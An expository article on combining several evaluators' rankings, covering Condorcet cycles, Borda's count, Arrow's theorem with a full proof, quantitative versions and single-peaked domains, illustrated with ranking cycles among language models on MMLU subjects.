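# Combining Several Evaluators' Rankings: Arrow's Theorem, the Ways Around It, and the Evaluation of AI Systems

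## Rankings from several evaluators and the majority cycle

Social choice theory studies how to combine the views of several people, or of anything else that can rank options, into one collective result. It grew out of the theory of elections, where a voting rule turns voters' rankings of the candidates into an outcome. Its best-known result is Arrow's theorem, which the American economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. He proved that, with three or more options, no rule can merge every possible combination of rankings into a single ranking while meeting a few conditions that look mild. Machine learning researchers have since adopted the theory because a modern benchmark (a standard set of tests for comparing AI systems) usually produces many rankings of the same systems, while a leaderboard can show only one.

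The difficulty already appears in a small example from published test data. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares three language models on Formal Logic, one of the 57 subjects in the multiple-choice test MMLU. The results come from HELM, a framework for testing language models that records accuracy (the share of correct answers), response time and answer length. The paper ranks the models separately by each measure, with higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter answers counting as better.

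| Place | Accuracy | Response time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

Suppose the three measurements count equally, and one model ranks above another when it does better on at least two of them. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, because it is faster and briefer. These comparisons form a cycle, so no ranking from best to worst agrees with all of them.

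These models (GPT-4-1106-Preview, Qwen1.5-14b and GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613) are several generations old and serve here only as an example. The example was also selected from a search for such cycles. Gordienko and colleagues searched many combinations of models and metrics and found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This shows that cycles occur in real data, but not how often.

Weighting the measurements does not help the majority method here, though it seems reasonable to count answer length less than accuracy when the whole answer to a multiple-choice question can be one letter and the gap between 1.00 and 2.00 bytes is a single character. With any positive weights, the cycle remains as long as each of the three measurements has less than half of the total weight. If accuracy has exactly half, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tie, but GPT-4 still beats Qwen1.5 and Qwen1.5 still beats GPT-3.5, so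 there is still no consistent ranking. If accuracy has more than half, the result is just the accuracy ranking, whatever the other two measurements are.

### The basic terms

An evaluator is anything that supplies one ranking or, in some methods, one set of grades. It can be a person, a language model that acts as a judge, a task or a metric. Evaluators are called "voters" in the older literature and in much of the work on AI. The alternatives are what the evaluators rank, such as candidates in an election, AI systems, or several answers to the same question.

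A ranking has to be complete, meaning that of any two alternatives, one stands above the other or the two are level. It also has to be transitive, meaning that if x stands at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x stands at least as high as z. If some alternatives are level, the ranking has ties, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) calls it a "weak ordering". A strict ranking has no ties. Ties are common in test data, since two models that answer the same number of questions correctly are level on accuracy. Where a method needs strict rankings, Gordienko and colleagues break ties by a fixed rule such as alphabetical order.

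Any measurement that gives each system a number also ranks the systems, because numbers are ordered. The ranking leaves out the size of the gaps. For example, a ranking by accuracy on Formal Logic puts GPT-4 above Qwen1.5 and Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, but it doesn't show that the first gap is 16 percentage points and the second is 9.

A profile is a list of rankings of the same alternatives, one from each evaluator. The three columns of the table above make up one profile. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns one collective result to each profile in its domain, the set of profiles the rule must handle. The rule must give a result even for profiles in the domain that nobody ever observes. Each rule is also defined for a fixed set of evaluators and alternatives. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, majority rule among two people and majority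 rule among three are different functions, even though the same words describe both.

There are a great many such functions. Three evaluators who rank three alternatives strictly can produce 216 profiles. For each profile, a rule can return any of 13 rankings (six strict ones, six with a two-way tie, and one with all three alternatives tied), so there are 13 to the power 216 possible rules, a number with 241 digits. Condorcet, Borda and their successors studied how particular rules behaved. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a rule ought to have and asked which rules have them.

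The Formal Logic example uses the majority relation. If N(x, y) is the number of evaluators that rank x strictly above y, then x is above y in the majority relation when N(x, y) is greater than N(y, x), and the two are tied when the numbers are equal. It is called a relation rather than a ranking because it may not be transitive. For example, x can be above y, y above z, and z above x, which is a majority cycle. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one by majority. Formal Logic has none, since each of the three models loses to one of the others.

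A 1952 theorem by the mathematician Kenneth May supports using majority rule to compare two alternatives. May set four requirements: the rule must accept every combination of votes, treat all voters alike, treat both alternatives alike, and respond to changed votes in the right direction (so that, in particular, one changed vote breaks a tie). He proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. Cycles can arise only with three or more alternatives, when the majority verdicts on different pairs have to be combined.

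### Condorcet and Borda

The French philosopher and mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet described the cycle in 1785, in his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions*. He still supported majority voting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommended in the same book deciding between each pair of alternatives by majority. The book also contains his jury theorem, one of the best arguments for majority voting. If jurors judge a question of fact independently, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half but below one, then the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror, and its probability of being right approaches one as the jury grows.

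His paradox needs only a group that splits into equal thirds. The first third ranks x above y above z, the second y above z above x, and the last z above x above y. Two thirds of the group then prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. The group's majority preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each member's ranking is coherent. The Formal Logic profile has exactly this form, with GPT-4 as x, Qwen1.5 as y and GPT-3.5 as z.

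Cycles can occur even when the majorities are large. Suppose the first of ten evaluators ranks ten alternatives in order from 1 to 10, and each later evaluator's ranking is the previous one's with the top alternative moved to the bottom. Then nine of the ten evaluators prefer 1 to 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on up to 10, but nine also prefer 10 to 1.

Jean-Charles de Borda had proposed a different method in 1781. His count gives each alternative points for its position in each ranking and adds them up. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the count to leaderboards, where with n models, first place on a dataset earns n − 1 points and the points go down to zero for last place. Totals are numbers, so they always sort into a ranking and a cycle cannot occur. On Formal Logic each model comes first once, second once and third once, so each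 earns 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 points. This three-way tie is not contradictory, but it doesn't help anyone who has to pick a model. Borda's count also breaks one of Arrow's conditions, because the order of two alternatives can depend on where a third one stands.

Ramon Llull had already proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus had proposed a variant of Borda's count in the fifteenth century.

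### How often a cycle arises by chance

For three evaluators and three alternatives, one can calculate the frequency of cycles by hand. There are six strict rankings of three alternatives, so three evaluators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. In the cycle x over y, y over z, z over x, each of the three majorities needs at least two evaluators, so the cycle needs at least six supporting votes. No evaluator can support all three comparisons, because a ranking cannot be circular. Each evaluator therefore contributes at most two votes, and the three together contribute at most six. So the cycle occurs only if every evaluator supports exactly two of the comparisons and every comparison has exactly two supporters.

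Only the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y support two of the comparisons, and each opposes a different one. If two evaluators held the same ranking, the comparison it opposes would have at most one supporter, so each evaluator must hold a different one of the three. The rankings can be assigned to the evaluators in six ways, and the cycle in the opposite direction arises in another six. Cycles therefore arise in 12 of the 216 profiles, which gives a probability of one in 18, or about 5.6 percent, if all strict rankings are equally likely and the evaluators are independent. *Beyond Arrow* reports a matching random baseline, in which 94.444 percent of such profiles have a transitive majority relation.

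Social choice theorists call the assumption that all rankings are equally likely "impartial culture". Under it, cycles quickly become more common as alternatives are added. For three random rankings, Gordienko and colleagues put the share of profiles without a transitive majority relation at about 32 percent with five models and about 86 percent with nine. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with three or more evaluators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of alternatives grows. Their proof covers impartial culture and a more general model in which some alternatives are more likely than others to rank high.

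These results are for randomly generated rankings. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on others, so rankings from real benchmarks usually agree more than random ones do. The one-in-18 figure is therefore a baseline for comparison with measured data, not a prediction.

### How AI evaluation takes this form

Researchers have fitted the evaluation of AI systems to this scheme in three ways, which differ in what plays the part of the evaluator.

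The most common choice is the task. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats each task in a benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, so the accuracy scores on MMLU's 57 subjects form a profile of 57 rankings. The paper distinguishes benchmarks that average the scores, such as BIG-Bench, from those that use only the order of the models on each task, such as HELM. HELM ranks models by mean win rate, which is how often a model places above a randomly drawn rival on a randomly drawn task. When there are no ties, this gives the same order as Borda's count. Some leaderboards use Borda's count itself, including the public leaderboard for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search and similar uses. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) extended that leaderboard to more than 500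 tasks in over 250 languages.

Using only the order is attractive because tasks then need no common scale. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, illustrate this with an imaginary pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronized swimming and tennis. Nobody knows how to convert baskets into seconds of cycling, but each event still produces a first, second and third place. One of the three contestants beats each of the other two in most of the events, which makes it the Condorcet winner, while under Borda's count the same contestant ties for first place with a rival.

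In the Formal Logic example the evaluators are metrics, so Gordienko and colleagues have a separate profile for each of the 57 subjects, with one ranking per metric, instead of a single profile with one ranking per subject. They then need a second step to combine the subjects' results. The same test results can be arranged either way, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right, but the choice matters. Rankings by two accuracy metrics will nearly always agree, whereas rankings by accuracy and speed often differ, because a highly accurate model can be slow.

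Finally, the evaluators may be judges, who often compare single responses rather than whole systems. Developers commonly train language models on the preferences of human labellers, who compare responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues treat the labellers as voters and ask when a reward model, which gives each response one score, can represent what the majority prefers. It can do so only if the majority relation has no cycle, because scores always put the responses in order.

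Language models now do much of this judging too. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) credits two 2023 projects, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, with establishing the practice. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes model judges that score responses, rank them or pick the better of two. *Who can we trust?* (2026) uses several models as a jury and combines their verdicts.

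A judge that only picks the better of two responses may not supply a ranking at all. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports, from earlier studies, that language models' pairwise preferences are frequently intransitive and that weaker judges do worse. In Condorcet's paradox, each evaluator is coherent and the cycle appears only when their rankings are combined, whereas here a single judge's verdicts already contain a cycle. Pooling several models can even reduce such inconsistencies, which tended to average out in the experiments of *Who can we trust?*. Arrow's framework takes coherent rankings as its input, so intransitive verdicts must be made consistent before the theorem applies to them. The simplest way to avoid the problem is to have the judge score each response separately and then sort the responses by score.

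## Arrow's theorem and its proof

Even when every evaluator supplies a coherent ranking, someone has to choose an aggregation rule. Arrow set five conditions for such a rule and proved that, with three or more alternatives and a finite number of evaluators, no rule meets all five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling the conditions "value judgments". He reworded them for the 1963 edition of his book *Social Choice and Individual Values*, and they have since settled into a standard form.

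### The five conditions

Universal domain requires the rule to give a result for every logically possible profile, meaning every list of complete and transitive rankings, with ties allowed. For three evaluators and three alternatives, allowing ties raises the number of profiles from 216 to 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197. Majority comparison violates this condition if its users leave the result undefined wherever the majority relation has a cycle.

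Collective ordering requires the result to be a complete and transitive ranking, again with ties allowed, for every profile in the domain. The majority relation violates this condition when the domain includes all profiles, as the Formal Logic cycle shows.

Weak Pareto requires the combined ranking to place x strictly above y whenever every evaluator does. A leaderboard that lists models alphabetically, regardless of test results, violates this condition, and so does a rule that outputs the reverse of one evaluator's ranking.

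Independence requires that, for any two profiles in the domain and any two alternatives x and y, if each evaluator orders x and y the same way in both profiles, the result must also order them the same way in both. The possible orders are x above y, y above x, and tied. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns of a common misstatement that records only whether each evaluator puts x at least as high as y. This treats a tie like a clear lead, which makes the condition more demanding than Arrow's.

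Borda's count violates independence. On Formal Logic, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Qwen1.5 tie at three points each. If GPT-3.5 had been more accurate than Qwen1.5, but still less accurate than GPT-4, every metric would order GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 as before. Yet Qwen1.5 would drop to two points while GPT-4 kept three, so GPT-4 would lead. Such a change can also reverse the order of two alternatives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with 15 voters and four alternatives, z leads x by 52 points to 51. One voter then rearranges a ranking without changing the order of x and z in it, and x leads z by 52 to 51.

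The no-dictator condition requires that no evaluator's strict ranking of a pair becomes the collective ranking for every pair and in every profile of the domain. A leaderboard that sorts by accuracy alone violates this condition. So does one that sorts by accuracy and uses speed only to break ties, because accuracy still settles every pair of models whose accuracies differ.

Non-dictatorship means what its name suggests only when the domain is wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a three-member committee that votes by majority, in which one member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. He is therefore always in the majority and counts as a dictator by the definition, though he only follows others. Similarly, if two accuracy metrics on a panel of three always agreed, each would count as a dictator under majority voting. Universal domain rules this out because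 it includes profiles in which the supposed dictator ranks x above y and everyone else ranks y above x.

### Two alternatives and three

With only two alternatives, majority rule meets all five conditions. No cycle can arise, and independence holds because there is no third alternative whose position could affect the result.

May's theorem, that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that meets his four requirements, has a short proof. Three of the requirements are anonymity (equal treatment of voters), neutrality (equal treatment of the alternatives, so that reversing every vote reverses the result) and positive responsiveness (an alternative that wins or ties must win if voters switch to it). Suppose n evaluators each vote for x or y. By anonymity, the result depends only on the number k who vote for x. Suppose k is more than half of n, but x does not win. If everyone reverses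 their vote, x has n − k supporters and, by neutrality, y does not win, so x either wins or ties. Now let enough evaluators switch to x to return its support to k. By positive responsiveness x must win, which contradicts the assumption. If exactly half vote for x, reversing every vote leaves the count unchanged but must reverse the result, so the result is a tie.

Arrow's conditions are looser than May's, so with two alternatives, rules other than majority rule also meet them. One is weighted voting in which no evaluator has more than half of the weight. Another, with three or more evaluators, keeps the current system unless two thirds of them prefer the challenger.

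With three alternatives and strict rankings, a rule that meets independence consists of separate two-alternative rules, one for each pair, as Keller (2010) points out in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. These rules can differ. One pair might be decided by simple majority and another by a two-thirds requirement. Each rule can be reasonable on its own, but their combined results must form a ranking in every profile. Condorcet's example shows that majority votes on the three pairs do not always produce a ranking, but it leaves open whether some other combination of rules would.

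### Decisive coalitions

According to *Arrow's Theorem Through a Fixpoint Argument* (Feys, 2019), Arrow's original proof showed that a "decisive" voter exists, and many other proofs have followed. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) and *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) use coalitions to prove that there is a dictator.

Take any rule that meets universal domain, collective ordering, weak Pareto and independence, for three or more alternatives and a finite number of evaluators. A coalition, meaning any set of evaluators, is decisive for x over y if the rule ranks x strictly above y whenever every member of the coalition does, however the other evaluators rank x and y. A coalition is simply called decisive if this holds for every pair of alternatives in both directions.

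The proof also needs a weaker notion of decisiveness. A coalition is weakly decisive for x over y if the result puts x above y whenever all members rank x above y and everyone else ranks y above x. Checking one such profile is enough, because each evaluator orders x and y the same way in all of them, and by independence the collective order of x and y must then be the same too.

A coalition able to win against unanimous opposition also wins when some of the others support it, but this needs proof because none of the conditions states that extra support for x cannot hurt x.

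### From one pair to every pair

Suppose a coalition C is weakly decisive for x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Then C is decisive for x over z. To see this, take any profile Q in which all members of C rank x above z, with no restriction on how the others order x and z. Now construct another profile, P:

| Evaluators | Ranking of x, y and z in P |
|---|---|
| Members of C | x, then y, then z |
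| Everyone else | y above both x and z; x and z in the same order as in Q |

Universal domain ensures that the rule gives a result for P. That result puts x above y, because C is weakly decisive for x over y and everyone else ranks y above x. It also puts y above z by weak Pareto, because every evaluator ranks y above z. Collective ordering makes the result transitive, so x is above z. Each evaluator orders x and z in P exactly as in Q, so by independence x is also above z in Q.

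A similar profile shows that C is decisive for z over y. The members of C rank z first, x second and y third. Everyone else ranks both z and y above x, and orders z and y as in the profile under test. The social ranking then puts z above x by weak Pareto and x above y because C is weakly decisive for x over y, so it puts z above y.

These two results allow either alternative in the pair to be replaced by a third. Starting from x over y, repeated replacement gives x over z, y over z, y over x, z over x, z over y and finally x over y again, this time with full decisiveness. The same replacements bring in any further alternatives, so C is decisive over every pair. The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* call this the contagion lemma and prove it with a single profile of four alternatives.

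This step excludes methods that apply different rules to different pairs. Independence alone would allow one set of evaluators to decide the ranking of x and y and another set to decide the ranking of y and z, but weak Pareto and transitivity together prevent this.

### From a larger coalition to a smaller one

Let D be a decisive coalition with at least two members, and divide it into two non-empty parts, A and B. Universal domain again guarantees a result for the following profile:

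| Evaluators | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Members of A | x, then y, then z |
| Members of B | z, then x, then y |
| Everyone else | y, then z, then x |

These are Condorcet's three rankings, with coalitions in place of his equal thirds. Everyone in D ranks x above y, so the result does too. The result must also rank y and z, by collective ordering, so there are two possibilities.

If z is above y, then B is weakly decisive for z over y, because the members of B rank z above y and everyone else ranks y above z. If z is not above y, then y is at least level with z, and since x is above y, x is above z by transitivity. The members of A rank x above z and everyone else ranks z above x, so A is weakly decisive for x over z. In either case, A or B is weakly decisive for some pair and therefore decisive over every pair.

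Majority rule shows how the proof fails without collective ordering. With three evaluators, any two of them are decisive under the majority relation. If we split such a pair into its two members, the profile in the table gives majorities for x over y, for y over z and for z over x. Transitivity would put x above z, but the majority puts z above x, so neither member becomes decisive. Majority rule therefore avoids a dictator only because its result is not a ranking. Borda's count always gives a ranking, but it avoids a dictator because its verdict on a pair in one profile need not carry over to other profiles in which the evaluators order that pair the same way. The proof depends on carrying verdicts over.

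### Down to one evaluator

Weak Pareto makes the coalition of all evaluators decisive. Any decisive coalition with more than one member contains a smaller decisive coalition. Because the number of evaluators is finite, repeating this step ends with a single decisive evaluator. That evaluator is a dictator, so the rule breaks the fifth condition, which proves the theorem. If the evaluators are MMLU's 57 subjects, six divisions are enough when each is as even as possible, leaving at most 29, 15, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1 subject. With infinitely many evaluators, the divisions could continue forever, so the argument would not produce a dictator.

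The *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* finish the proof differently. They show that the coalition of all evaluators is decisive, that exactly one of any coalition and its complement is decisive, and that the members shared by two decisive coalitions also form a decisive coalition. Mathematicians call a family of sets with these properties an ultrafilter. On a finite set, an ultrafilter consists of all the sets that contain one particular member, and here that member is the dictator.

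When all rankings are strict, the dictator prefers one alternative in every pair, so the combined ranking is the same as the dictator's. Copying one ranking also satisfies weak Pareto and independence. For strict rankings of three or more alternatives, the dictatorships are therefore exactly the rules that meet the other four conditions, much as majority rule is the only rule that meets May's conditions. When rankings can have ties, the theorem does not determine how the rule orders alternatives that the dictator ranks equally.

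### Two meanings of independence

Arrow's independence compares two profiles of the same alternatives. People who run leaderboards often worry instead that adding a new model will make two older ones change places, although nobody has retested them. Stability under added alternatives means that this never happens. Stability compares results for different sets of alternatives, and each of Arrow's rules covers one fixed set, so stability is a property of a family of rules with one rule for each set.

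Borda's count also fails this test. When only GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 are compared on Formal Logic, GPT-4 gets two points and Qwen1.5 gets one. Adding GPT-3.5 to the list makes GPT-4 and Qwen1.5 tie. This failure comes from adding a model, whereas the earlier failure of independence came from changing GPT-3.5's accuracy in a fixed list of three.

A rule can meet one condition without the other. Suppose a leaderboard sorts by accuracy when it has an even number of models and by speed when it has an odd number. It satisfies independence because it follows a single metric's ranking for any fixed list, but adding one model can reverse the whole order. Now suppose the organizers compute Borda's count once for a closed list and delete a model's row if its developer withdraws it. The remaining models keep their order, but that order still depends on where the metrics ranked the withdrawn model, which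 violates independence.

If a family has a rule for every set of alternatives, including every pair, and is always stable, it also satisfies independence. Removing all the alternatives except x and y leaves their order unchanged, so their order in any larger set is the one that the rule for x and y alone would give. That order depends only on how the evaluators rank x and y. Arrow's theorem therefore applies to such a family even if its designers care only about stability.

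One of Arrow's own examples blurred the distinction. He asked readers to imagine that a candidate dies after the poll, and argued that the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. He then restated this as a requirement about two different sets of individual rankings that agree on the available candidates. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's ranking changes in the example, only the list of available candidates. In Arrow's framework, the collective ranking already covers every candidate, including the one who dies, and the group chooses the highest-ranked survivor. The death cannot reorder the survivors under any rule, so the example does not test the condition it is meant to support.

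Arrow's original wording made the two ideas easy to confuse because it mentioned both a smaller set of alternatives and a second profile. Under his condition, if two profiles agree on a set of available alternatives, the group must make the same choice from that set in both. Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had mistaken his condition for a different one, and Bordes and Tideman argued in 1991 that he had not. The theorem holds either way, since its proof uses only the comparison between profiles.

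### How much variety the proof needs

Universal domain is a much stronger assumption than the proof requires, as Arrow already knew. Each profile in the proof specifies the order of only three alternatives and leaves the positions of the others open. It is therefore enough for the domain to include, for any three alternatives, every combination of the evaluators' rankings of those three.

Three alternatives form a free triple if, for every way the evaluators could rank those three, some profile in the domain contains those rankings. The free triple property means that every set of three alternatives is free. The chain property is weaker still, since it requires only that a chain of free triples, each sharing two alternatives with the next, connect every pair of alternatives to every other pair. A coalition that is decisive over one pair in a free triple is decisive over every pair in it,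 including the pair shared with the next triple, and so is decisive over every pair in that triple too. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits Campbell and Kelly's 2002 survey with versions of the theorem that use these conditions.

With three evaluators and ten alternatives, there are about 4.8 × 10^19 profiles of strict rankings, but 216 well-chosen ones are enough to make one triple free for strict rankings. The proof then yields one evaluator who settles the order of every pair in that triple. Suppose a benchmark covers a hundred systems and everyone knows in advance how the tests will rank 97 of them. If the tests could still rank the other three in any combination of orders, a rule that meets the remaining conditions must always order those three as one particular test does.

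### How rare the contradictions can be

The theorem guarantees only that at least one profile leads to a contradiction. With three alternatives and n evaluators there are 6^n profiles of strict rankings, so if all are equally likely, the theorem guarantees only that the probability of a contradiction is at least 1 in 6^n. For 57 evaluators this bound is less than one in 10^44. Without a stronger result, we could not exclude the possibility that a rule fails only on profiles that nobody would ever see.

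The quantitative versions of the theorem rule this out for strict rankings drawn independently for each evaluator under impartial culture. They keep independence but allow the result to contain cycles. The distance between two rules is the probability that they give different results for such a random profile.

The first such result came from Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*. For three alternatives, let f be +1 if the rule puts x above y and −1 if it puts y above x. Define g in the same way for y against z, and h for z against x. The result is a cycle exactly when f, g and h are all equal, so

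probability of a cycle = (1 + E[fg] + E[gh] + E[hf]) / 4,

where E is the average over random profiles. For a dictatorship each of these averages is −1/3. Of the six possible rankings, only x-y-z and z-y-x give f and g the same sign, while the other four give them opposite signs, and (2 − 4)/6 = −1/3. The three averages then add up to −1 and the probability of a cycle is zero, as it should be. For majority rule with a very large number of evaluators, each average is about −0.22, which gives a probability of about 8.8 percent. The French mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud had calculated this value in 1952.

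Kalai's theorem covers balanced rules, for which each alternative in a pair comes out ahead exactly half the time. For these, none of the averages can be below −1/3, and all three reach it only if the rule copies one evaluator's ranking or reverses it. Kalai proved that this remains approximately true when cycles are merely rare. There is a constant K, the same for any number of evaluators, such that if the probability of a cycle is below ε, the rule differs from some dictatorship with probability less than Kε. (Reversed dictatorships count as dictatorships here, because the theorem does not assume weak Pareto.)

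Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, removed the requirement of balance and extended the result to any number of alternatives. Rules that are not balanced can avoid cycles even if they are far from a dictatorship. With three alternatives, for example, a rule that always ranks the same one first never produces a cycle. Mossel therefore first described every rule that satisfies independence and never produces a cycle. Such a rule divides the alternatives into blocks and always ranks the blocks in the same order. Within a block of three or more alternatives, one evaluator dictates the order. Within a block of two, any rule is allowed as long as each alternative comes out ahead in some profile. Mossel then proved that a rule that satisfies independence and rarely produces a cycle must agree with one of these rules on most random profiles. If each alternative in every pair also comes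 out ahead reasonably often, the rule must be close to a dictatorship. How rare the cycles have to be depends on the closeness required but not on the number of evaluators.

The bounds are weak. In Mossel's main theorem, the probability of a cycle has to be below exp(−C/ε^21) for a constant C, which is extremely small for any useful ε. Keller improved this to a constant times (ε/k²)³, where k is the number of alternatives, and showed that the cubic dependence on ε is essentially the best possible, but described the constant as extremely low. For 57 evaluators and three alternatives, a version of Mossel's theorem with explicit constants implies that a rule with a cycle probability below about 4 × 10^−15 agrees with a cycle-free rule on at least 73 percent of profiles. That is far stronger than the one-in-6^57 guarantee, but it guarantees little about a rule that produces a cycle once in a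 thousand profiles.

Mossel also reports a related result that is more informative about practical rules. Among balanced rules that give no single evaluator much influence, majority rule is the least likely to produce a cycle. So with many independent evaluators and three alternatives, no such rule can have a probability of a cycle appreciably below majority rule's 8.8 percent.

Another version covers rules that always produce a ranking. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (2009) reports earlier work showing that if such a rule satisfies independence on a large share of profiles, it agrees with a dictatorship on a large share of them. Borda's count treats all evaluators alike and is far from any dictatorship, so it must violate independence on more than a negligible share of random profiles.

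All these results assume that the evaluators' rankings are independent of one another. Mossel's theorem allows some rankings to be more likely than others, provided that each has some chance of occurring and is as likely as its reverse. Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, studied evaluators who influence each other. In their main model, which has three alternatives, a profile is less likely the more its evaluators disagree about pairs of alternatives, and a parameter β sets the strength of this effect. The quantitative theorem still holds when β is below 3/4. When β is above 3/4, Arrow's theorem remains true, but the probability that majority rule produces a cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of evaluators grows.

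Agreement has this effect only when it is widespread. In a second model, each evaluator is correlated with just one partner, and the quantitative theorem holds however strong the correlation is. In both models, each evaluator alone is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, so no alternative starts out better than the others.

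## The case for restricting the domain: single-peaked rankings

The proof of Arrow's theorem relies on profiles in which the evaluators rank three alternatives in widely different ways. In 1948, two years before Arrow published his theorem, the Scottish economist Duncan Black described a large class of decisions in which many of those profiles never arise. Suppose a parliament has to choose an income tax rate. Each member has an ideal rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) point out in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that it would be surprising if a politician whose favourite rate was 20 percent put 70 percent second and 40 percent third. The same goes for a board that sets a price or housemates who set a thermostat. Black showed that majority voting works when everyone judges the options along the same dimension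 in this way, even if they disagree completely about which option is ideal.

Arrow's own reason for wanting a wide domain also supports leaving some profiles out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted rules to handle many profiles because people have to choose a rule before they know the rankings. The more they know in advance about how the evaluators judge, the fewer profiles the rule has to handle.

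### What single-peaked means

Alternatives can be ordered along a line, such as tax rates from lowest to highest. An evaluator's ranking is single-peaked on that line if, on each side of the evaluator's favourite, alternatives nearer the favourite rank higher. A profile is single-peaked if all its rankings are single-peaked on the same line.

On a graph with the alternatives in order along the bottom and height showing how well each one ranks, the curve for a single-peaked ranking rises to the favourite and then falls. If the favourite is at one end of the line, the curve only rises or only falls. An equivalent test, often easier to use, is that among any three alternatives, the one between the other two on the line never ranks below both of them. An evaluator's top two alternatives, top three and so on therefore always form an unbroken stretch of the line.

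The definition does not restrict how an evaluator ranks alternatives on opposite sides of the favourite. A member whose ideal rate is 20 percent may rank 10 percent above 40 percent or the other way round. The definition uses only the order of the alternatives along the line, not the distances between them.

### Black's theorem

Black proved that the majority relation is a ranking if the profile is single-peaked, the number of evaluators is odd, and their rankings are strict.

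To see why, arrange the evaluators from left to right by the positions of their favourites, breaking ties in any order. If there are 2k − 1 evaluators, the kth is the median evaluator, with k − 1 on each side. Let c be the median evaluator's favourite and let a be any alternative to the left of c. The median evaluator and the k − 1 evaluators to its right all have their favourites at c or further right. For each of them, c either is the favourite or lies between a and the favourite, so all k rank c above a, and k is a majority of 2k − 1. The same argument with left and right exchanged shows that c beats every alternative to its right, so c is the Condorcet winner.

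If we remove c from every ranking, the remaining alternatives keep their order on the line and in each ranking, so no dip can appear and the profile is still single-peaked. The favourite of the new median evaluator therefore beats every other remaining alternative. We can then remove that favourite too, and repeat until no alternatives remain. Each alternative beats all those removed after it, so the majority relation is a ranking.

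The median evaluator can change from one round to the next. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, the alternatives lie on a line in the order a, b, c, d, and three evaluators rank them a-b-c-d, b-c-d-a and c-b-a-d. The second evaluator is the median in the first round, so b wins. But the other two evaluators both rank a above d, so the majority order is b-c-a-d, which matches none of the three rankings.

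A direct argument also rules out cycles. Suppose three alternatives formed a majority cycle, and let m be the one in the middle of the line. One of the others, p, beats m, and the third, q, beats p. Any two majorities share at least one evaluator, so some evaluator ranks q above p and p above m. That evaluator puts the middle alternative below both of the others, which a single-peaked ranking never does. This argument doesn't require an odd number of evaluators.

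On a domain of single-peaked profiles with an odd number of evaluators and strict rankings, majority rule therefore satisfies collective ordering. It satisfies weak Pareto and independence on any domain, and it has no dictator as long as the domain includes, for each evaluator, a profile in which the majority overrules that evaluator on some pair. Arrow's proof fails at the step that divides a decisive coalition, because that step uses Condorcet's three rankings, in which each alternative comes last once. When three alternatives lie on a line, only the two outer ones can come last, so the domain excludes such a profile.

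### An example from test data

Gordienko and colleagues find a single-peaked profile in Human Aging, another of MMLU's subjects:

| Model | Accuracy (percent) | Response time (seconds) | Answer length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: GPT-4-0613 | 83.4 | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| B: GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7 | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| C: GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | 76.2 | 0.380 | 1.013 |

Accuracy ranks the models B, A, C, time ranks them C, A, B, and length ranks them A, C, B. Each metric puts a different model first, as in Formal Logic. But here A never comes last, so the line B, A, C, with A in the middle, fits all three rankings. In Formal Logic each model comes last on one metric, so no line fits all three.

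The favourites, from left to right on this line, are B for accuracy, A for length and C for time. Length is the median evaluator, so A beats both other models. C beats B because it ranks higher on both time and length. The majority order is therefore A, C, B. Gordienko and colleagues report that no change of up to 5 percent in the models' response times would alter this order.

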